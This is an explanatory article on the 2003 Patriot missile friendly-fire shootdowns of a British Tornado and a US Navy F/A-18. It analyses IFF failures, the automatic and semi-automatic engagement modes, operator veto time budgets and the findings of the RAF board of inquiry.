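# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the human veto in automated air defence

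## How an air defence crew approves or stops a shot

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, and in both cases people could have stopped the shot. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that late on 22 March a battery mistook a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes on radar emissions) and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on a bombing run near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported in *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

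Patriot is a ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical (short-range) ballistic missiles. Each battery, or fire unit, has its own radar, control station and launchers, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that 89 states have air defence systems. Its history of these systems is largely about crews having less time to act. Gunners in the Second World War still followed enemy aircraft by hand, but supersonic aircraft and guided missiles left too little time for that, so designers passed more and more of the work to computers. People were often left with a veto, an act that stops an engagement the machine has recommended or would otherwise carry out. If no one uses the veto and the target is a friend, the result is friendly fire, which the military also calls fratricide.

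### From detection to intercept

An engagement starts when a radar detects an object. The system measures the object repeatedly to build a track, which is a running record of its position, speed and assigned identity. Crews and computers then work from the track. Electromagnetic interference can produce a track where there is no object. *Patriot Wars*, by the US Army engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), reports that the F/A-18 engagement began this way, with a false track of a ballistic missile.

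Next, software classifies the track as an aircraft, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile or other type by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), describe two ways to identify whom an object belongs to. Positive identification relies on physical evidence, such as a radio reply, a visual sighting or a known point of origin. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Commanders publish routes, heights and times, and crews presume an aircraft friendly as long as it keeps to them. If it strays and nothing else identifies it, they may treat it as hostile. Some systems, including Patriot and Aegis warships, can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this saves work in a crowded sky but can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians.

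The decision to fire comes only after this. If there are several targets, the computer ranks them. A launcher releases an interceptor, which manoeuvres towards the target and destroys it by hitting it or exploding nearby. US doctrine separates the authority to classify a track as friendly or hostile (identification authority), to ready a weapon against it (commit authority) and to fire (engagement authority). Even a unit that holds both commit and engagement authority must make the engagement decision separately.

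### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. It has several modes, which can work together. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1, which was unencrypted. Mode 4 was encrypted, and a correct reply in that mode is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy would need the keys to produce one.

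A missing IFF reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The transponder may have failed, or the battery may lack the current codes. Many small drones carry no transponder. In the Tornado case, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure, and that the Patriot battery had not loaded its Mode 1 codes. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but aircrew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

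Rare faults matter when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days of war. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a hundred had a dead transponder. There would then be 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so about 98 per cent of the silent objects would be friendly. With one failure in a thousand, silent friendly flights would still outnumber missiles by more than four to one. Crews can also use speed, height and direction, which considerably reduce the number of objects that could be mistaken for missiles. But the board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises.

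A crew may also count the same evidence twice. The Ministry of Defence noted that Patriot's software already took the lack of an IFF reply into account when it classified hostile missiles. A crew that then checks for a reply and finds none gains no new evidence that the target is hostile.

### Semi-automatic, automatic and supervised

In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but does not fire until a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. The same crew may sit at the same screens in both modes, but an inattentive crew lets a real missile through in semi-automatic mode and lets a mistaken shot go ahead in automatic mode.

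Hawley describes work in automatic mode as supervisory control, or being on the loop, where a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when needed. A person in the loop makes all or most of the decisions, and Hawley puts Patriot's semi-automatic mode in this class. Bode and Watts draw the line differently, using a five-step scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It runs from people who deliberate over each target to programs that attack without any human involvement. On their scale, a crew that approves a target the program has chosen is already on the loop, one step above a crew with a time-limited veto. They argue that at machine speed the two can become the same in practice. That seems right for a crew that approves every recommendation, but the defaults still differ, because a system that needs approval does not fire if the crew does nothing.

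According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the technology is. The 2023 wording, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", and it includes weapons that an operator supervises. An air defence system in automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even with a full crew watching it. The 2012 version specifically allowed supervised weapons of this sort to defend manned bases, vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a further update to the directive within 90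 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

Rules of engagement, the orders that state when a unit may fire and on whose authority, apply in every mode. Under US doctrine, they never remove a commander's right to defend the unit. A unit can follow these rules and still fire on a friendly aircraft, and the battery that shot down the Tornado complied with the self-defence rules then in force.

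### Where a person can intervene

In semi-automatic mode, the operator can stop a shot by doing nothing. Justifying that decision is harder, because if the track is a real missile, people on the ground may be injured or killed. The operator needs evidence beyond the system's recommendation, such as the battalion's wider air picture, a flight plan or a voice report from an air controller. The battery that shot down the Tornado had little such evidence. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a nearby battery.

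To halt an automatic launch, an operator has to know that the system is in automatic mode, notice which track it is about to engage, find a reason to doubt the engagement and give the command to stop, all before the system fires. Long quiet watches and habitual trust in the machine make each step harder.

Commanders can also block all shots by keeping the launchers on standby, because the system cannot fire from a standby launcher even in automatic mode. US commanders did this after the Tornado shootdown to get what Hawley calls a "second look". Standby blocks justified shots as well as mistaken ones, and it protects friendly aircraft only until someone lifts it. Whoever lifts it must know what mode the batteries are in. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, a battalion officer ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and a battery in automatic mode fired.

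Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, but the command must take effect before the interceptor reaches its target. A crew that has just judged a track hostile is unlikely to reverse itself within seconds without new information, such as a late IFF reply, a change of course or a radio warning. Someone must also still be watching that track rather than the next one.

Commanders can set limits before any target appears. They can restrict the zones and kinds of target a battery may engage, route friendly aircraft away from it, or narrow the classification criteria. They can also order a weapons control status of free, tight or hold, from least to most restrictive. These limits are a veto only in a loose sense, because commanders set them without looking at a particular track. Commanders have time to think, but they must forecast what weapons the enemy has, where friendly aircraft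 will fly and where the batteries will stand. A mistake in the forecast affects every later engagement. The British board thought Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, because they covered missiles available worldwide, while the known threat was from Iraq's missiles.

### The time budget

Apart from limits set beforehand, all of these acts have to fit into seconds or, at best, a few minutes. The time available for a decision to fire is roughly

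T = (detection range − launch range) / closing speed − machine processing time

where launch range is the range at which the target must be when the interceptor leaves the launcher. It is farther out than the planned point of intercept, because the target keeps coming while the interceptor flies.

These figures are illustrative and describe no real system. A radar detects a target 60 kilometres away, flying straight at the battery at 1 kilometre per second. The defenders want to hit it 10 kilometres out, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. The target covers 10 kilometres in that time, so the interceptor must launch when the target is 20 kilometres away. The target reaches that point 40 seconds after detection. If the computer needs 5 of those seconds to build and classify the track, T is 35 seconds.

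The crew's own time comes out of that. Allow 5 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to send another IFF query and call a neighbouring unit, and 5 to decide and operate the control. Ten seconds are left. With everything but the closing speed unchanged, the results are:

| Closing speed | Launch range | T | Left after 25 seconds of crew time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km/s | 15 km | 85 s | 60 s |
| 1 km/s | 20 km | 35 s | 10 s |
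| 2 km/s | 30 km | 10 s | none (15 s short) |

Doubling the target's speed from 1 to 2 kilometres per second cuts T by much more than half. The target covers the distance sooner and has to be farther away at launch, while the computer still takes 5 seconds.

In semi-automatic mode, the crew must approve a shot within T. A crew trying to stop an automatic launch may have less time, because the software can fire before T runs out. Being able to abort the shot in flight gives the crew up to 10 more seconds in this example. If one operator spends 15 seconds checking each track, three tracks take 45 seconds, which is more than the total time available at 1 kilometre per second. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that in a mass attack a commander may have to settle for less certain identification, and a higher risk of friendly fire, to keep an attacker from getting through. Hawley notes that when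 the target is a tactical ballistic missile, there is often too little time to refer the decision to a headquarters with better information.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been a check that needed no radio link. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to engage early and to trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, every second of waiting would have left them less time to stop it.

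So a crew can have time and authority and still not stop a mistaken shot. The 2003 shootdowns and the record of other air defence systems raise the question of when a crew can actually use its formal power to stop a shot. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued in 2020 that Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, seem to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, aim at munitions and leave the crew an override. Bode and Watts, who discuss that argument, think that an override is not enough and that operators must also understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. An inspector can confirm that a control station has an override, but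 establishing whether a crew met the other conditions is much harder and requires a close look at what the operators knew and when.

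## How Patriot's automatic mode selects and engages targets

According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for Patriot units, the only manned part of a battery during an air battle is the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter. Its crew controls the radar remotely. A computer steers the radar's beam electronically, so the flat antenna does not rotate. This one radar searches for targets, tracks them, sends IFF queries and guides the interceptors. Up to eight launchers stand between 120 metres and a kilometre away. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a later manual, each launcher holds either four PAC-2 missiles or 16 of the newer PAC-3s, which destroy targets by hitting them. Soldiers at the launcher turn a key that passes control to the station, and then have one minute to move at least 90 metres away.

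Two operators, an officer and an enlisted assistant, work at consoles in the station, while a third soldier handles communications. The Army assigned one operator to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure the battery did not fire at friendly aircraft. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, describes an officer who identifies targets and makes decisions, and an assistant who supplies track information and fires.

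The battalion has a similar shelter, where a tactical director and an assistant oversee up to six batteries. The battalion has no radar of its own, but its computer merges the batteries' tracks. The director and assistant decide when two batteries identify the same object differently, and they can order a battery to fire or cease fire. A battery's digital link works only with other Patriot units, so tracks from Air Force or Navy radars have to come through the battalion. If the link to the battalion fails, the battery has only its own radar and whatever neighbouring batteries can send.

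### From track to target

When it classifies a track, the software treats, for example, a steep, very fast descent as a sign of a ballistic missile and a fast approach straight at the radar as a sign of an anti-radiation missile. It must also determine whether an object is friendly or hostile, and the 1987 manual sets out a points system for doing this with aircraft. The computer adds points for friendly signs, such as flying in a safe-passage corridor or giving a correct IFF reply. It subtracts points for hostile signs, such as coming from enemy territory, entering a prohibited area or jamming the radar. Every few seconds it compares the total with set thresholds and assigns an identity.

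The real weights are secret, but invented ones can illustrate how the system classifies aircraft. Suppose a correct unencrypted IFF reply earns 30 points, flying in the corridor earns 20, and entering a prohibited area costs 40. The system classifies a track as a friend at 40 points or more, as hostile at minus 30 or less, and as unknown in between. A returning friendly aircraft that replies from inside the corridor scores 50 and is classified as a friend. If its transponder fails, it scores 20 and becomes an unknown. If it then leaves the corridor and enters a prohibited area, it scores minus 40 and is classified as hostile.

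An operator's identification of a track overrides the computer's, with two exceptions. A valid encrypted Mode 4 reply immediately makes the track a "true friend", even if an operator has marked it hostile, although an operator can then revoke that label. Marking a track unknown only clears its earlier identity, and when identification is automatic, the computer then assigns a new one.

Identity and weapons control status together determine whether the computer may fire by itself. The U.S. Army gave these rules for aircraft in 1987:

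| Identity | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind of friend | No shot | No shot | No shot |
| Unknown | Automatic shot allowed | No automatic shot | No automatic shot |
| Hostile | Automatic shot allowed | Automatic shot allowed | Manual shot only |

The computer next checks whether an eligible target threatens anything on a list of places to defend, each with a priority from 1 to 8. A battery counts as one of those places only if someone has entered it. For each threatened place, the computer works out how long the battery can still wait:

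time to last launch = target's time to reach the defended place − interceptor's flight time

If a target is 60 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the target, the crew has 35 seconds to launch. If the interceptor needs more than 60 seconds, the target could reach the airfield before being intercepted.

The computer then puts targets in a queue, ordered mainly by the importance of what they threaten, and recalculates the queue every second. Operators see it as a list beside a map of tracks, but the list does not reorder itself. A track number blinks when the displayed order is out of date, and the operator has to press a switch to see the new one. On the map, a broken hexagon marks a queued target and becomes solid when the battery fires. Bertuccelli thought that the display was cluttered with defended areas, control zones, masked terrain and predicted intercept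 points.

### The moment of decision

Up to this point the two modes work much the same way. In semi-automatic mode, a countdown shows when a shot will first have a good chance of success. The operator should press the engage switch after that countdown reaches zero and before the time to last launch runs out.

In automatic mode, the countdown shows how long remains before the computer fires. The crew can set an "operator override time" of 0 to 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target must stay on the queue before the computer engages it. A dash beside the countdown marks a target that is otherwise ready and is waiting only for this review. This is the crew's best opportunity for a veto, but a setting of zero eliminates the review period. With a long setting, the battery may be unable to give the crew its full review and still fire in time, as when a target appears with 8 seconds to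 last launch and the override time is 15 seconds.

Just before launch, the computer sends a last IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid Mode 1 or Mode 3 reply puts it on hold. If the IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips the check. The check does not protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, and it does not work in Mode 1 if the battery has not loaded the codes. If the interceptor misses, the computer considers the target for engagement again.

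In his 2017 account, Hawley describes a "discontinuity" between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. Semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot, while automatic mode was a different way of fighting, with a different origin. The two modes still seem to fit adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces.

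### Logic from the edge of space

A systems engineer at Patriot's prime contractor once told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic had been adapted from Safeguard, the first operational US anti-ballistic-missile system, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once a person gave permission to start, the computer did most of the rest.

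The evidence for this origin is one remembered conversation, but Hawley's argument about the poor fit does not depend on it. Few objects, and no friendly aircraft, fly where Safeguard was meant to fight. A missed warhead could destroy a city, while a mistaken shot would probably only waste an interceptor. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft, missiles and false radar returns are harder to tell apart, and a mistaken shot can kill a friendly crew.

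In the crowded airspace of 2003, Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft relative to the number of flights, but these mistakes were still a large share of its engagements. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US batteries, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two were fratricides. Mistakes therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements, although Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 coalition flights.

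Hawley calls software "brittle" when it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The points system can fail this way because the computer adds up the evidence and assigns one of a few identities, however thin or contradictory the evidence is. It can label a track unknown, but in a weapons-free area it can still fire on an unknown track. A person might notice that the "hostile" track is where a returning flight should be, or that its radio has probably failed, but only with enough time and experience. Army tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks.

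Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" at which operators can influence an engagement. Judging by the 1987 manual, this seems slightly overstated. A crew could change a track's identity, put a hold on a target, alter the weapons control status of an area or return to semi-automatic mode. It could also switch off the radar, which destroyed any interceptors in flight but left the battery blind. Still, most of these controls either overruled a result or changed the rules for everything in an area. The crew could choose among three sets of weights, for peacetime, rising tension and war, but could not change the weights themselves or require stronger evidence for one doubtful track. Launcher standby, which commanders resorted to in 2003, was even less selective.

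It is also unclear how reluctant the Army was to use automatic mode. Hawley recalls that the guidance was not to use automatic mode when Patriot entered service in 1984, and that the Army embraced it after the 1991 Gulf War. Yet by 1987, before automatic fire was first used in combat against missiles, the Army was calling automatic the "preferred engagement mode" because it expected future battles to be very intense. The guidance may have changed between 1984 and 1987, or different parts of the Army may have disagreed.

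### The case for automatic fire

The Army had good reasons for that enthusiasm. When several interceptors are in the air, the computer has to reserve radar time to guide each one, choose launchers and predict intercept points that move every second. No crew could do these calculations by hand. The Army also expected automatic identification to be faster and more consistent than manual work, leaving operators free to study unusual cases. These are good reasons to have a computer prepare a shot, but not to let it fire without approval.

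The short time available for decisions is a better argument for automatic operation. CSIS's *Patriot* notes that the system was designed to counter aircraft, and the Army added a limited defence against ballistic missiles only from 1988. Hawley considers a ballistic-missile engagement too complex and too short for people to control each step. He puts the decision time in the Tornado case at under 10 seconds, while the Ministry of Defence put it at about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither allows time for much discussion.

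A large attack leaves even less time for each target. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile. He allows about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and 20 seconds to select and prepare a launcher. Detection and launcher preparation leave 140 to 200 seconds for verification. A crew that verifies one missile at a time could check 14 to 20 in that time at its fastest, but only two or three at its slowest. The interceptor's flight time reduces these numbers further. If an attacker fires more missiles than the crew can check, some will get through because nobody has approved a shot at them.

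Although Hawley criticises automatic mode, he argues that operators who insist on approving each shot, or who supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack. He blames the 2003 shootdowns on too much trust in the machine, but he regards too little trust as a failure too.

The number of people each possible error would kill also matters. Bertuccelli suggests that failing to fire at a ballistic missile could lead to thousands of deaths, and that hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If we use 1,000 and 10 as round numbers, and p is the probability that the target is a real missile, firing saves lives on average when 1,000 × p is greater than 10 × (1 − p). This is true for any p above about 1 per cent, so on those figures a crew should fire even when it thinks the target is probably friendly. However, the threshold depends heavily on how many people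 the missile threatens. If it threatens two soldiers and the aircraft carries a crew of two, the threshold is 50 per cent.

There is also combat evidence for automatic fire. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco credit Patriot with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in automatic, operator-monitored mode in both Gulf wars. The 1991 record is disputed. Theodore Postol of MIT, quoted by Bertuccelli, thought the intercept rate might have been as low as zero. The 2003 record is much firmer. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that batteries held fire on six more Iraqi missiles because the missiles were going to land where there was nothing to protect.

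But nine engagements in 30 days is far from saturation. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but poorly matched the actual conditions of the war. One compromise is to use automatic mode only during such an attack. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, borrowing Sheridan's term, describe an operator who switches modes for a ballistic missile as "trading" control with the computer. The crew then has to judge when to hand over control and when to take it back. Batteries can also run in automatic mode for ballistic missiles alone, but this protects friendly aircraft only if the software does not mistake one for a ballistic missile.

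### Who decides now

Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 came closer to the kind of battle automatic mode was built for. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the defence probably the largest single use of Patriot in US history, according to Military.com's *Trump Said He OK'd Iran's Plan* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* reports that two batteries with about 44 American soldiers remained on the base. One missile got through, but commanders had already moved most of the aircraft away, so the batteries presumably had far fewer friendly aircraft overhead than in 2003.

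In Caine's description of the crew, a person is firmly in charge. In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid Air*, he says soldiers at the launchers turn a key to hand control of the missiles to a lieutenant, who then has about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail". Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base* quotes him calling that young tactical director the "sole person responsible" for defending the base. This account fits a lieutenant who approved every shot or one who supervised batteries in automatic mode. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement authority over all Patriot shots. Caine and Hawley can both be right if senior commanders delegate that authority before an attack, as they would almost have to when the crew has two minutes.

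The Army is also moving Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that lets crews combine tracks from different radars and fire from launchers outside their own battery. In 2007 Hawley listed a planned system of this kind among those for which the Army was developing new ideas about human supervision. A crew that sees an aircraft through several radars should have better grounds for a veto than one that relies on its own. But public sources do not establish which targets IBCS may engage automatically or how long a crew has to stop it. A better air picture also does not by itself change what happens if the crew does nothing.

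### Patriot's task in 2003

U.S. Army doctrine in *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) assigned Patriot to protect forces and important sites from every kind of airborne threat, from very low to high altitude. Its task in the Iraq war was much narrower. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned air defence role. The deployment was still large, with up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries.

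Shooting down aircraft was not the batteries' job, which should have made friendly aircraft safer, but it also meant that their safety depended heavily on how the software classified them. A battery generally had no reason to engage a track labelled as an aircraft. If the software labelled the same object a ballistic missile, the battery was there to destroy it. If it labelled the object an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire in self-defence, under criteria that the British board thought far too broad. Crews also had a personal reason to take the anti-radiation label seriously, because such a missile targets the radar, and the cable linking the radar to their station is only 38 metres long, according to the 1987 manual.

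## The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator, were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after attacking south-west Baghdad, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). Their Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair flying with a larger group of coalition aircraft. The Ministry of Defence dates the shootdown to 2348 on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait. The three-hour gap suggests that the earlier time is Greenwich Mean Time and explains why sources disagree about the date. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, the notice naming the two men, gives Saturday 22 March, while FlightGlobal (2004) gives 23 March.

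### From descent to impact

Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before engine start and found it working. On the way back into Kuwaiti airspace, Main and Williams did their own checks and noted that the IFF switches were set correctly. Air traffic control had cleared them to land, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Main then began to descend. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), which drew on a briefing by a British defence official, describes a rapid descent from 23,000 feet. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, calls it a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway.

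The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed the symbol for one coming directly towards the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew then launched a single interceptor in self-defence. It hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly, before either had begun to eject.

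A person appears to have authorised the shot. Nationwide News' *Patriot battery chief apologises for fatal blunder* (2003) reported within days that a US lieutenant at the battery had pressed the launch button. If so, the battery would not have fired without action by the crew. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon test director, expected investigators to examine the automatic mode as a possible cause. The British board did not list it among the causes.

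The battery's location is less certain. The Times and Nationwide News put it on the border between Kuwait and Iraq. McCarthy puts it near Camp Doha, the land forces' headquarters in Kuwait, with its battalion headquarters close by. The border seems more likely, because the Ministry's notice places the engagement near there and a battery close to its battalion headquarters is unlikely to have needed another battery to relay its radio messages to that headquarters.

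### How the chances to stop the shot disappeared

The RAF board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The others were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft, and the instructions given to aircrew.

Some of these chances had passed long before the Tornado came near the battery. The board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any IFF query during the mission. An RAF unit armed with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked departing aircraft, but it did not report the Tornado or log a fault. McCarthy suggests that the unit's equipment may have failed, or that its crew either did not query the aircraft or did not notice that it failed to reply. If the transponder was not working from take-off,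 coalition units had the whole flight to Baghdad and back to discover the fault.

Main and Williams had little chance of discovering the IFF problem themselves, because a power failure of the kind the board suspected might not show up in the cockpit. The board ruled out external damage and concluded that Williams had not switched the IFF off, deliberately or by accident. Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* reported that the US investigation blamed the shootdown "in major part" on an incorrect IFF setting. The British explanation seems better supported, because the board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and evidence that Williams had checked the switches, but it is still an inference.

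Commanders could also have kept the Tornado away from the battery. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while the land commander at Camp Doha had operational command of the Patriot units. Each headquarters had liaison staff, but the board concluded that ZG710 might have flown a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were and what their missiles could reach. Main kept to the published speeds and heights and, according to Dawn, was in a pre-planned "safe" corridor. Patriot's points system presumably gave no credit for that once the software had classified the track as a missile.

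The board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. They almost certainly did not affect this flight, since the crew thought the IFF was working.

The battery was using generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles and had no Mode 1 codes. The missing data link helps explain both, because a battalion normally uses that link to send its batteries their settings. But McCarthy points out that the battalion could have passed narrower criteria over the voice relay for the crew to enter by hand. The crew could also have entered the Mode 1 codes by hand. This preparation would have taken minutes or hours, and people had time for it before the Tornado appeared.

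The Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft. The board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely, and McCarthy treats them as a double-check on Mode 4, but they would have helped only if the fault affected Mode 4 alone. If the transponder had lost power, it would probably not have replied in any mode. The RAF had tested only Mode 4 on the ground, as its procedures required, so nobody knows whether Mode 1 was working when the aircraft left.

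Narrower missile criteria look like the more promising safeguard, because they would not have depended on the Tornado's equipment working. They could have left the Patriot crew exposed if Iraq had possessed a weapon that intelligence officers did not know about. The Times reports that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, but the crew could not have known that on the third day of air strikes.

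The rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire based on the software's mistaken classification and a missing IFF reply. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF from "being classified" as an anti-radiation missile. This wording does not separate the software's classification of the Tornado from the crew's response, which the rules governed.

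The Cove reports that the battery was at weapons tight and argues that, with such a poor view of the airspace, it should have been under tighter control. But a stricter order might not have helped, because the right of self-defence applies even at weapons hold. A rule requiring some independent sign of attack, such as detection of the aircraft that had launched the supposed missile, could have stopped the shot. It would also have exposed the battery to a real missile if its radar had not seen the launching aircraft.

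The crew's training was the last safeguard against a mistaken launch. British defence sources told The Times that the crew was inexperienced. The board considered the crew fully trained, but found that its training had covered generic threats and had not focused on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), part of the problem went back 12 years, during which tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". An officer trained in this way had little reason to doubt an anti-radiation-missile symbol.

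### One minute or ten seconds

Three accounts give very different times for the engagement:

| Time | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 seconds | Hawley, 2007 | The "engagement decision" timeline |
| About 1 minute | Ministry of Defence, 2004 | Time the crew had to decide whether to engage |
| 3 minutes | The Cove | Classification of the Tornado to its destruction |

The Ministry's figure of a minute is the better-supported estimate of the time available, because it comes from an inquiry into this engagement that had witness statements from both countries. Hawley gives his figure in passing, in a sentence about how quickly Patriot crews must decide on ballistic missiles, but the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. His figure still deserves some weight because his team had read documents from the official inquiries.

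The Ministry describes how much time the crew had available, while Hawley may be describing how much they used, or only the last stage before launch. A crew trained to engage early could have had a minute and used ten seconds of it. Nationwide News' description of a "split-second decision" would fit that reading, but none of these sources gives a second-by-second timeline to confirm it.

The minute might instead come from a calculation of distance. The Times places the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery when the interceptor struck, and describes this as one minute's flying time. But that is the flying time the Tornado had left, so it does not measure how long the crew had to decide. Covering 16 miles in a minute would also require a speed of 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and implausible for an aircraft coming in to land. BBC News gives 16 miles as the distance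 to the air base, so one of the reports may have confused the battery with the base.

The three-minute figure looks too long given the Tornado's descent, unless the software classified the aircraft before it started down. If the Tornado started down from 23,000 feet, it had lost 5,062 feet when the interceptor hit it. The board found that its flight path met the missile criteria as the descent began. If three minutes then passed, the aircraft descended at no more than about 1,700 feet per minute on average, which fits poorly with a rapid descent. One minute for the decision and half a minute for the interceptor's flight would allow an average of up to about 3,400 feet per minute. The descent does not help to choose between one minute and ten seconds, because the software could have classified the Tornado partway down.

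What could have prevented the shootdown depends on how much time the crew had. In ten seconds, an officer can read a symbol, see that an IFF query has failed and decide whether to fire, but can do very little to check whether the symbol is right. If the crew had only that long, the people who set the criteria and wrote the rules would have largely decided the outcome in advance. A minute is long enough to repeat the query, study the track and see whether it changes course, so the crew's training and firing doctrine would have mattered much more. With three minutes, even a slow call through the neighbouring battery might have been possible.

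### Would waiting have saved the aircraft?

There are good reasons to accept the board's view that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile largely because of how it was flying, and the aircraft met the criteria only once it began to descend. To land, it would have had to slow down, level off and line up with a runway, which a missile homing on the radar would not do.

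Reclassifying the Tornado as an aircraft would probably also have been enough to prevent a shot. Without a working transponder, it might have been classified as unknown rather than friendly, but the battery had no assigned role against aircraft, and at weapons tight it could not engage an unknown one without some other reason to fire in self-defence.

The board did not publish an estimate of how soon the classification would have changed. The criteria were very broad, so the Tornado might have kept meeting them for some time if its route kept it pointed at the battery. Theodore Postol, the MIT critic of Patriot's 1991 record, suspects a different cause, according to MIT Technology Review: interference between nearby Patriot radars created false targets, which the system then matched to real aircraft. If that happened here, a change in the Tornado's path might not have corrected the track.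 The board's account is simpler, since the descent alone met the criteria.

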